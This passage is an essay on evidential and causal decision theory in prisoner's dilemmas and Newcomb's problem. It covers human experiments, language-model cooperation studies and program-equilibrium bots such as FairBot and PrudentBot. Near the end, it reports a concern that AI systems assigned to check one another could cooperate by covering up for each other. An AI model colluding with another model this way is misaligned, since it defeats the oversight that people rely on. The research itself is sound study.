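Al-Nowaihi and Dhami think the population is a mixture of evidential and causal reasoners. Hammond considers such a mixture in a very large group, where a fraction ρ of the players reason evidentially and everyone else defects. Even an evidential reasoner can then expect at most a fraction ρ to cooperate. With the payoffs of 8, 4, 10 and 0, cooperating is worth at most 8ρ to her, while defecting is worth at least 4. So she has a reason to cooperate only if evidential reasoners make up more than half the population. Under the proportional rule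 for the boxes, more than 1 in 1,000 could be enough.

### Voters and cold water

A better way to test for evidential reasoning is to change what an act is a sign of while keeping its effects the same. Quattrone and Tversky did this in two experiments in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). In the first, 38 students held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold for longer after exercising, and others were told the opposite. The students tended to change how long they kept their arms in the water to match what they had been told was a sign of good health, although this could not improve their hearts.

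In the second experiment, students imagined that they supported one of the parties in an election. Some read that the result would depend on how many of each party's supporters voted, and others read that it would depend on people who supported neither party. A single vote had the same effect on the result in both versions. In the first version only, a student could take her decision to vote as a sign that other supporters of her party would vote too, and more students in that version said they would vote. Generosity and civic duty should have been equally strong in both groups. The main weakness is that the students were stating intentions about an imaginary election, which took no real effort.

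Surveys of real voters are less informative. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami reproduce figures for American presidential elections from 1952 to 1988. In 1980, 87% of Jimmy Carter's voters expected him to win, and 80% of Ronald Reagan's voters expected Reagan to win. These voters may have been projecting their preferences onto others, but they may also have been thinking wishfully or talking mostly to people who agreed with them. Strong evidence can outweigh such habits, as in 1984, when only 29% of Walter Mondale's voters expected him to beat Reagan. The figures also concern which candidate people supported, whereas the evidential argument for voting is about whether to vote at all.

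Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni studied like-minded people in a public goods game. They ran one round, sorted the players into groups by how much they had contributed, and had each group play ten more rounds. The group of top contributors came close to the best possible result in several rounds. Evidential reasoners would cooperate like this if they thought they were among people like themselves, but so would people who give as long as others do. Repeated play also gives selfish players a reason to keep cooperation going.

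### Fischer's similarity threshold

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed a rule that makes more exact predictions. Let p be a player's own estimate of the probability that the other player will make the same choice as she does. She expects pR + (1 − p)S from cooperating and pP + (1 − p)T from defecting, so she should cooperate when

p > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

If T is 3, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, the threshold is 3/4. A player who thinks there is an 80% chance of a match expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. At 70%, she expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting. For Lewis's game, the formula gives his threshold of 0.5005. Fischer's rule is in effect evidential decision theory for a player who thinks a match is equally likely whichever choice she makes.

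Fischer tested the rule on 215 students, using two sets of payoffs and varying how similar the students thought the other player was to them. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Similarity threshold | Low similarity | High similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **0.63** | 33% | 59% |
| **0.80** | 25% | 34% |

Both differences are in the direction the rule predicts. But people may be kinder to someone who seems like them, and kindness is easier when the payoffs favour cooperation, so kindness could produce similar results. A more demanding test would be to ask each player to estimate p and check whether cooperation rises sharply once the estimate passes the threshold.

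Projection is harder to rule out than generosity, because an evidential reasoner also has to project. Her choice can be evidence about the other player only if she thinks they are alike. But projection alone should not make strong projectors cooperate more often than weak ones, since a strong projector who leans towards defecting will expect defection. *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that people who project their own attitudes onto others do cooperate more, independently of any concern for their reputation or self-image. Fischer's rule predicts this, because a strong projector has a higher p. However, this is only a correlation, and some other trait might make people both project more and cooperate more.

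To separate evidential reasoning from generosity, an experimenter could toss a coin to decide the other player's move but still pay that person the winnings. A generous player would have as much reason to cooperate as before, but her choice would no longer be evidence about the other player's move. Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger found signs of evidential reasoning when people faced other people but not when they faced something non-human. The coin toss would separate evidential reasoning from generosity better than this comparison does, because people may not feel generous towards a machine.

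### Players who think their intentions show

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) gives a causal explanation for much of the same evidence. Its players suspect that others can partly detect their intentions. A player who intends to cooperate believes that, if she changes her mind, each of the others has probability α of noticing and defecting in response. Otherwise, she expects each of them to cooperate with probability β.

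In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b. Cooperating is worth βb − c to her on average. If she defects, the chance that the other player cooperates falls from β to (1 − α)β, so defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. She should therefore cooperate when

αβb ≥ c.

The product αβ is the correlation gap, and in Lewis's game it would have to be at least 0.001. But here the gap exists because the other player reacts to what she notices, so even a causal decision theorist who held these beliefs would cooperate.

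The model also predicts how the size of the group matters. In a public goods game with N players, suppose that every dollar anyone contributes pays ρ dollars to each player. Contributing is then rational when

αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, this requires at least 11 players. Larger groups make cooperation easier because each player who notices a change of mind costs the defector another ρ dollars. Under the proportional rule for the boxes, group size would make no difference.

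The opposite is true of price competition. Suppose several firms sell the same product, and the one with the lowest price gets all the customers. Cooperating means charging the highest allowed price, which is profitable only if every other firm does the same, much as under the all-others rule. If the highest price is $100, the lowest is $10 and β is 0.8, cooperating is irrational with 12 or more firms, however transparent they are.

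Experiments have found both effects. People cooperate more in public goods games when the group is larger, and less in games between competing firms when there are more firms. But Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that a model of generosity by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin also predicts both effects. In that model, people care about their own payoff, the total payoff, and the payoff of whoever ends up worst off. So the effect of group size can't show which explanation is right.

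The model explains Shafir and Tversky's result, because a player who already knows the other's choice can't lose by being found out. It is less obvious why people would worry about being found out in a laboratory, where they usually play anonymously through computers. Capraro and Halpern suggest that they bring their beliefs from everyday life, where other people often do find out. An experimenter could test this by having the other player choose first and seal the answer in an envelope. A translucent player who understood the arrangement would then have no reason to cooperate, but an evidential reasoner would still have the same reason.

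### Language models

Experimenters can easily run the same language model twice, whereas they can't make two people think exactly alike. As with people, though, a high rate of cooperation is not enough to establish why the players cooperated. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of prisoner's dilemmas, while its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, cooperated in only 16%. Neither model had any information about how similar the other player was.

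In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. They told the model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, and varied the figure from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

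Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often on the grounds that defecting is dominant for both players. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten answers.

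In many of their written calculations, the models treat the similarity percentage as the chance that the other player copies their choice, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff when the similarity is above 50%. This agrees with Fischer's threshold of 75% for the same payoffs, because both amount to a correlation gap of 0.5. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation enough to lower the threshold to 20%, the models that had responded to similarity began to cooperate at lower percentages, as the calculation predicts.

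Generosity seems to play little part. Kundu and colleagues had another model sort the reasons in the written answers into 17 categories. Maximising one's own payoff was common at every level of similarity, and concern for the total payoff was rare. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers. The models were presumably trained on plenty of text about Hofstadter and Newcomb's problem, so the results show that they can apply the argument, but not that they would have found it by themselves.

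The models also judged the quality of the evidence poorly. In a further test with five models, Kundu and colleagues described the similarity score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, which has no bearing on how anyone will play. Gemini and Claude responded to it much as they did to meaningful scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason in the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

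Cooperation fell when there were three players. In this public goods game, each player had one point to keep or contribute, and every contributed point gave each of the three half a point. Gemini still cooperated at high rates at 60% similarity and above, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped altogether. Kundu and colleagues point out that if each of the others has a 50% chance of matching a player's choice, there is only a 25% chance that both will. That would justify caution under the all-others rule, but in this game each matching contributor adds half a point whatever the third player does, so the threshold is still 50%.

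## When players can read each other's decision procedures

Kundu and colleagues told each language model only how similar the other player was, as a percentage. A computer program can learn much more about another program by reading its source code. Game theorists have studied this since the 1980s. In their models, each player writes a program to play for her, and each program receives the full text of the others before it chooses. The players submit their programs at the same time and still cannot talk to each other.

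Hofstadter's players leave the thousand because they are certain that everyone reasons alike, and a small doubt about this can undo the argument. A program that reads its opponent can instead leave the thousand if the opponent will do the same, and take it otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes Ken Binmore, who argued that a rational player must be ready for opponents who don't reason as she does, and should be able to exploit their mistakes. He suggested modelling the players as programs that exchange their code before the game, although he still thought cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational.

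In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs from which no player can gain by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives the definition for any number of players.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest conditional cooperator leaves the thousand if the other program's text is identical to its own and takes it otherwise. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described such a program in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

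Suppose Alice and Sue both submit CliqueBot in Lewis's game. The texts match, so each gets $1,000,000. If Alice submits anything else, Sue's program takes its thousand, which leaves Alice's box empty, so Alice gets at most $1,000. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. CliqueBot takes its own thousand against any other program, and gets $1,001,000 if that program always leaves the thousand or $1,000 if it always takes it. CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

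Its weakness is that it also defects against conditional cooperators that are written differently. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect even if they differ only by a comment that doesn't affect how the code runs. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld gives an example in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Each of them would get $1,000. Players who can't talk beforehand to agree on a text would have to write the same one by chance.

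Looser comparisons of text are easy to abuse. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, once entered a tournament in which many programs cooperated if they found a particular string in the opponent's code. Oesterheld thinks the winning program in an earlier tournament contained the words that other programs looked for but defected anyway.

Programs that compare each other's texts can also sustain very unequal outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold her to. In Lewis's game, that minimum is $1,000. Suppose Alice's program always leaves the thousand and Sue's leaves it 60% of the time, but each program takes it if the other's text is not the expected one. Alice then averages $600,000 and Sue $1,000,400. Alice can't improve on this alone,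 because any other program would get her at most $1,000. Hofstadter's argument, by contrast, rules out such an outcome in a symmetric game.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev first analysed, leaves the thousand if it can prove that the other program will leave its own thousand against FairBot, and otherwise takes the thousand. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about computer programs.

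If the other program always leaves the thousand, FairBot quickly finds a proof that it will, and leaves its own. FairBot finds no such proof about a program that always takes the thousand, so it takes the thousand too. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot can't be exploited, meaning it never leaves its thousand when the other program takes the thousand.

When two FairBots meet, both leave the thousand, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious because each program needs a proof about the other, whose act depends on finding a proof about the first. That circularity might suggest that both searches would fail and both programs would take the thousand.

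Let C be the statement that both FairBots leave the thousand. If C has a proof, both programs will find what they need and leave the thousand, so C will be true. Löb's theorem implies that this "if" is enough to guarantee that C has a proof. The reasoning uses another sentence, L: "If L has a proof, then C is true." Logicians have a standard way of constructing sentences that refer to themselves like this. The argument then goes as follows:

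1. Suppose L has a proof.
2. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, since anyone can check the first proof line by line.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of C.
4. Because of how FairBot works, C is then true.
5. So if L has a proof, C is true. But that is exactly what L states, so steps 1 to 4 are a proof of L.
6. Since L has a proof, so does C, by step 3. Both programs find it and leave the thousand.

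Barasz and colleagues give a formal version for two FairBots with different texts. Let A mean that the first program leaves the thousand against the second, let B mean that the second leaves it against the first, and let □X mean that X has a proof in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

- □B → A and □A → B, from the definition of FairBot.
- □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
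- □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from the two lines above.

Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □X → X, it also proves X. So Peano arithmetic proves A ∧ B, and both programs cooperate. The two programs don't need to have the same text, and can even be written in different languages.

The outcome depends on what each program tries to prove. Some programs take the thousand if they can prove that the other will take it, and otherwise leave it. Two of these programs both take the thousand, by the same argument with the two acts exchanged, even though cooperating by default makes them sound more generous than FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found similarly surprising results for the formal rules of institutions, such as companies that can read one another's bylaws. Some designs cooperate when one would expect them to defect.

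A real program can't search for proofs forever, so a working FairBot has to stop after checking all proofs up to some length. Andrew Critch later showed that two such programs still cooperate if both limits are high enough, even when the limits differ. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalized the theory of these limited programs in the proof checker Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

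FairBot still passes up $1,000 whenever it plays against an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot leaves the $1,000 only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. FairBot passes both tests, but an unconditional cooperator fails the second. To prove that FairBot would defect against a defector, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system would prove anything, including that a defector cooperates, so PrudentBot uses slightly stronger axioms for the second test.

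They defend defecting against unconditional cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the virus is cooperating with her in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out to infect friends. Still, no program can do best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program alone.

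### Simulating the other player

Proofs about a complicated program may be impossible to find. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives large neural networks as an example. Running such a program is much easier than proving things about it, so a conditional cooperator could run its opponent and copy the result. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes.

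Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple solution. With a small probability ε, the program leaves the thousand without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two of these "ε-grounded FairBots" meet, one of the simulated programs eventually leaves the thousand without running a simulation of its own. Every program further up the chain copies that choice, so both players get $1,000,000. If ε is 1%, the chain has 99 simulations on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the other player's previous move.

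A defector can exploit this program, but only a little. If ε is 1% and Sue submits a program that always takes the thousand, she averages $11,000, whereas she would have got $1,000,000 by cooperating. A player who takes the thousand in Newcomb's problem also averages $11,000 if the predictor is 99% accurate. The amounts match because the program here predicts Sue's act by simulation and ignores the prediction 1% of the time. In Lewis's game, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as ε is no more than 99.9%. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit is two-thirds.

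The table shows how each program fares in Lewis's game, with its average payoff.

| Program | Against one that always leaves the thousand | Against one that always takes it | Against a differently written version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Takes it: $1,001,000 | Takes it: $1,000 | Takes it: $1,000 |
| **FairBot** | Leaves it: $1,000,000 | Takes it: $1,000 | Leaves it: $1,000,000 |
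| **PrudentBot** | Takes it: $1,001,000 | Takes it: $1,000 | Leaves it: $1,000,000 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot (ε = 1%)** | Leaves it: $1,000,000 | Leaves it 1% of the time: $990 | Leaves it: $1,000,000 |

The players may also choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded version, which simulates its opponent, cooperate with each other. If FairBot leaves the thousand, the simulating program does too, so FairBot is in effect facing a copy of itself and Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program if it tolerates that program's small chance ε of cooperating with a defector; otherwise it defects. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the others.

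### Three or more players

Barasz and colleagues listed games with more than two players as an open problem. One new difficulty is that each programmer has to decide how many of the other programs must cooperate before their own does.

A strict version of FairBot leaves the thousand only if it can prove that all the others will. Löb's theorem still applies, because a proof that everyone leaves the thousand would give each program the proof it needs. If everyone submits this program, they all get $1,000,000, and nobody can gain by switching to another. But a single faulty program or unconditional defector makes everyone take the thousand. Under the proportional rule with 101 players, the other 100 then get $1,000 each, instead of the $990,000 they could have had by cooperating anyway.

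A more tolerant version might leave the thousand if at least 99 of the 100 others provably do. It would keep cooperating despite one stray program, but any single player could then submit an unconditional defector and get $1,001,000, so universal cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. A milder punishment would work better. Suppose each program still leaves the thousand 99.8% of the time when exactly one of the others has an unexpected text. A lone defector then averages $999,000, $1,000 less than it would get by cooperating, and the others still get about $988,000 each. Tolerance is pointless under the all-others rule, since one defector empties everyone else's box anyway.

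Simulation is harder to extend to more players. With three players, the obvious approach is for each program to leave the thousand with probability ε and otherwise simulate both of the others. But each simulation can start two more, and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is less than one half, the process may never end. The probability that it ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 1%. More generally, the programs can fail to finish whenever each starts more than one simulation on average. With 101 players who each simulate all the others, ε would have to be at least 99% to avoid this, so each program would check what the others do at most 1% of the time.

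Simulating just one other player, chosen at random, avoids this problem. In Cooper and colleagues' three-player dilemma, each cooperator gives 1 unit to everyone, including herself, and each defector keeps 2 for herself. If one player always defects, each of the other two ends up defecting with a probability p that satisfies

p = (1 − ε)/2 + p × (1 − ε)/2.

The first term is the chance of simulating the defector directly, and the second is the chance of simulating the other cooperator and finding that it defects. Solving for p gives p = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). The defector gains 1 by defecting and loses 2p, so cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is no more than one-third.

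The same method works under the proportional rule with n players, where one defector makes each of the others defect with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε(n − 2)). With 101 players and an ε of 1%, this probability is about 50%, so a defector gains $1,000 but loses nearly $500,000 on average. In a group of 8 billion, the same programs' simulations would almost never reach the defector. The average loss would exceed $1,000 only if ε were below about 1 in 8 million, which would require chains of simulations averaging at least 8 million steps.

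Copying a random player works in these games because taking the thousand punishes everyone, so the programs don't need to identify who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 by moving 3 units from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may have defected only because she simulated player 2 and saw a defection there. Player 1 can't tell whom to blame, and no arrangement of single simulations can sustain cooperation.

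The programs can solve this problem if they all read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs on lists with numbers removed from the beginning. This lowers their counts, so no chain of simulations can be longer than the original count. The simulations form an imaginary repeated game in which each program has a record of what everyone did in the earlier rounds, including who defected first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so storing the results keeps the running time manageable. Cooper and colleagues prove that with these programs, players can achieve any payoffs available to them as a group, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit her to.

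If each program has its own random numbers, the same method can fail when two players need to punish a defector together. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Suppose the first pirate's program defects three-quarters of the time, depending on its random numbers. Each of the other programs detects this at most three-quarters of the time, and one may detect it when the other doesn't, so they often fail to hire lawyers together and the first pirate averages more than 10 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation in this game unless one can punish another by not finishing.

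The boxes games don't have this difficulty. Under the proportional rule, each player's contribution adds to the others', and Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough for games of that kind. Under the all-others rule, a single punisher can empty a defector's box.

### Seeing only how similar the programs are

Few real players can read each other completely. Barasz and colleagues think people's ability to read one another only slightly resembles the access their programs have to each other's source code. They consider governments and companies closer, but still don't think the results apply to them in any simple way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a less demanding case, in which each program sees only a noisy measure of how different the two programs are.

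The main example has the same form as Lewis's game. Each player submits a threshold, and her program leaves the thousand if the measured difference between the two thresholds is no greater than her own. The measured difference is the actual gap plus a random error, drawn separately for each program, that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If Alice's threshold is 1/2 and Sue's is 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so Alice's program leaves the thousand a quarter of the time and Sue's half the time.

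If both thresholds are 1, the measured difference never exceeds them, so both programs always leave the thousand. Suppose Alice lowers her threshold by a small amount x. Her program then takes the thousand with probability 2x, because her threshold has fallen by x and the measured difference has risen by x. Sue's program takes it with probability x, because only the measured difference has changed for her. On average, Alice gains 2x × $1,000 and loses x × $1,000,000, so she should keep her threshold at 1. The same reasoning works whenever the large prize is at least twice the small one.

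However, any other threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it, and so is always defecting. The equilibria also depend on how the errors are distributed. If the large prize is exactly twice the small one and the errors follow a bell curve, the players leave the thousand at most half the time in any equilibrium.

A suitable measure of difference can sustain any outcome that gives both players at least their guaranteed minimum, including very unequal ones. But *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also proves that, under certain conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. The game must be symmetric, and the effects of the players' acts must add up, as they do in Lewis's game. The measure must treat both players alike and be lowest between exact copies, and high readings must reveal little about the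 other program. Under these conditions, a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other player's program.

The same work tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. All 26 pairs that started from random settings ended up at or near mutual defection. Another 28 pairs first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents, and 26 of these reached partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks can therefore find cooperative equilibria, but they need this kind of practice first.

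Duclaux and colleagues study a more general kind of partial information, in which each program receives a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. This information can range from the exact program to nothing at all, which puts the players back in the original game. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, better information allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. They see this as a possible danger when AI systems are supposed to check one another's work, because the systems could cooperate by covering up for each other.

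### Acausal cooperation or an ordinary equilibrium?

When players choose programs, they don't need acausal reasoning to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Sue have both submitted FairBot. If Alice replaces hers with an unconditional defector, Sue's program won't find a proof and will take its thousand, which costs Alice $999,000. Her choice of program causes this loss, so she should keep FairBot even under causal decision theory. Nobody sends a message, but each program works like a promise that the other player can check. Lewis's condition 2 no longer holds, because Alice's choice of program affects whether she gets the million.

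*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* takes the same view of its own players, who choose policies for other agents to follow. Analysing the game from their position avoids the dispute over what an agent should do in Newcomb's problem, but the dispute applies again once the programs are running. Their code is then fixed, and neither program's act affects the other's. A program that chose its act by causal decision theory would take the thousand. FairBot leaves the thousand because it follows a fixed rule and never compares the payoffs. A causal decision theorist therefore has a good reason to submit FairBot, but no reason to choose as FairBot does if she plays the game herself.

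People usually have to play the game themselves rather than submit a program to play it. If Sue has studied how Alice thinks and can reliably predict her, Alice is in much the same position as a running program, because Sue has already predicted her choice. The decision theories then disagree as they do in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, Alice should take the thousand, and under the logical decision theories, she should leave it. Barasz and colleagues compare the exchange of source code to Newcomb's problem and write that alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work.

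Players who submit programs still have to decide which equilibrium to aim for, because two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. To rely on CliqueBot, Alice must expect Sue to write exactly the same text, and she may have no reason to expect this unless she thinks they reason alike. FairBot requires much less agreement. Leaving aside opponents that specifically punish FairBot, it gets the same payoff as an unconditional defector when the opponent always defects, $1,000 less when the opponent always cooperates, and $999,000 more when the opponent is another FairBot. Alice should therefore prefer FairBot to an unconditional defector unless she thinks an unconditional cooperator is more than 999 times as likely as another FairBot.

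Similarity can support cooperation without any such causal link. Kundu and colleagues define a "similarity equilibrium", in which all players of a symmetric game use the same strategy. A player who considers switching assumes that each of the others has probability b of making the same switch and otherwise keeps the old strategy. The result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0 and, as in Hofstadter's argument, the uniform outcome that is best for everyone when b is 1. In the game with thresholds, lowering Alice's threshold makes Sue's program more likely to defect. A player's switch here causes nobody else to switch, so she needs an acausal reason to count the others' changes as a consequence of her own.

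In large groups, players can also get stuck at universal defection under this kind of equilibrium. Under the all-others rule with 101 players, everyone leaving the thousand is an equilibrium once b reaches about 1 in 100,000. But everyone taking it remains an equilibrium until b exceeds about 93%, because a player who switches to leaving the thousand gains only if all 100 others switch with her.

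## How cooperating differs from one-boxing

Suppose Alice leaves the thousand when a predictor fills her box. Whether this commits her to leaving it when other players' choices fill the box depends on why she left it, and on whether a fellow player differs from a predictor in a way that matters. Philosophers have proposed several such differences since Lewis published his construction. Some would change what it is rational for Alice to do, while others would change only how closely the other player's choice is likely to match hers.

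### Lewis's case for treating them alike

Lewis thought that people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem and people who cooperate with a like-minded partner hold "one opinion in two guises". The first group believe that players who leave their thousands will probably get their millions, and the second believe that players who cooperate will probably have partners who cooperate too. Lewis considered both beliefs justified, though he would still take the thousand in both games.

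If Lewis was right that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb problem, it is inconsistent to leave the thousand when facing a predictor but take it when facing an equally reliable partner, or to do the reverse. The partners don't have to be good reasoners. Lewis pointed out that two people may be alike because they are both rational or because they are both prone to the same kinds of irrationality.

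Other philosophers accepted the comparison but not Lewis's advice. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already called the dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. He thought the prisoners could escape the dilemma if both their choices were predictable and one prisoner acted as leader and the other as follower. Leslie agreed with Lewis that the games are alike but concluded that players should cooperate in both. Philip Pettit also classed the dilemma as a Newcomb problem in *The prisoner's dilemma is an unexploitable Newcomb problem* (1988).

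Lewis's argument commits Alice to cooperating only if the sums of money and the reliability are comparable. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives an example in which the large prize is only $1,100 and the small one is still $1,000. For cooperating to have the higher expected payoff, average reliability then has to exceed about 95.5%, instead of the 50.05% required when the large prize is $1 million. If Sue matches Alice's choice 90% of the time, Alice expects $990 from leaving the thousand and $1,110 from taking it. An evidential decision theorist would therefore defect against Sue in this game but, by the same reasoning, cooperate with her if the large prize were $1 million.

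Whether one-boxing commits Alice to cooperating also depends on why she one-boxes. Under EDT, a correlation matters whatever its cause. But Neal one-boxes only when the predictor simulates the player, because the player might then be the simulation. Sue is not simulating anyone, so someone who one-boxes for Neal's reason can defect against her even if the two are very much alike.

Functional decision theory falls between these two. It favours cooperating with an exact twin, but perhaps not with a partner who merely reasons similarly. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the theory leads to defection when the twins are more realistic.

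One machine learning result suggests that the two attitudes tend to go together. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training the language model Kimi in dilemmas against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which rewards some choices over others. Afterwards, the model expressed more support for causal decision theory. Training on one problem can therefore shift a model's general opinions, but this could happen whether or not consistency requires it.

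### Four outcomes or two?

José Luis Bermúdez has argued since 2013 that nothing can be both a real prisoner's dilemma and a real Newcomb problem. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has to take all four outcomes seriously, including the two in which the players choose differently. On Bermúdez's reading, Lewis's construction works only if the players know they are similar enough to simulate each other. But if Alice is confident of that, she must regard it as practically impossible that they will choose differently. Bermúdez concludes that she can no longer believe she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

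Badici replies that Lewis never required this much confidence, since Sue's choice can serve as the prediction even if it predicts Alice's poorly. If their choices match 60% of the time, all four outcomes are real possibilities, and an evidential decision theorist still has ample reason to leave the thousand. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also rejects Bermúdez's argument and defends Lewis's position.

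If Alice is certain that Sue will match her, only two outcomes are possible. The same is true of Newcomb's problem with a flawless predictor, so if certainty turns the dilemma into a different problem, it does the same to Newcomb's. The causal argument doesn't depend on the unmatched outcomes being likely, because it concerns how much more Alice would have had by taking the thousand, given what Sue did. Whether or not impossible outcomes should count in the comparison, they can be treated the same way in both games.

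The objection is even weaker in large groups. If each of 100 other players matches Alice 99% of the time, and their errors are independent given her choice, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will choose differently from her. Alice therefore has to take many mixed outcomes seriously, even though she is nearly certain that each person will match her. So Bermúdez's point is about how strong the correlation is, and it gives Alice no reason to treat a partner differently from an equally reliable predictor.

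### Agreement without correlation

In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991), Jordan Howard Sobel defended the more limited view that only some prisoners' dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and only some Newcomb problems are prisoners' dilemmas.

His 1985 argument about dilemmas concerns players who are nearly certain that they will choose alike. In Newcomb's problem with a very reliable predictor, the prediction must be nearly certain to match whichever choice the player makes. Two prisoners can be nearly certain to choose alike without meeting this condition. Suppose Alice is 99% sure that she will leave the thousand and, for unrelated reasons, 99% sure that Sue will leave hers. The chance that they choose alike is then about 98%. But if Alice took the thousand, she would still think there was a 99% chance that Sue would leave hers. Her correlation gap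 is zero, so even under EDT she should take the thousand.

Sobel accepted that psychological twins face both problems at once, because they think alike and so each one's choice is evidence that the other will choose the same. Whether Alice faces both problems depends on why she expects agreement. Badici accepts Sobel's example but denies that it counts against Lewis, because Lewis meant people who reason similarly, not people who happen to be heading for the same choice.

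Lewis's measure of average reliability handles the example correctly. The match is 99% reliable if Alice leaves the thousand and 1% reliable if she takes it, so the average is 50%. Lewis was willing to call even this case a version of Newcomb's problem, since Alice still cannot affect whether she gets the million. Anyone who reserves the name for problems in which causal and evidential reasoning disagree will agree with Sobel that some dilemmas are not Newcomb problems. The dispute is partly about a name, and both sides can give Alice the same advice.

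The distinction is easy to miss when Alice joins a large group whose members she has already watched cooperate. Her confidence that she will make the same choice as nearly everyone else then comes from their record, so it does not commit her to cooperating, even if she is a one-boxer.

### Track records and repeated games

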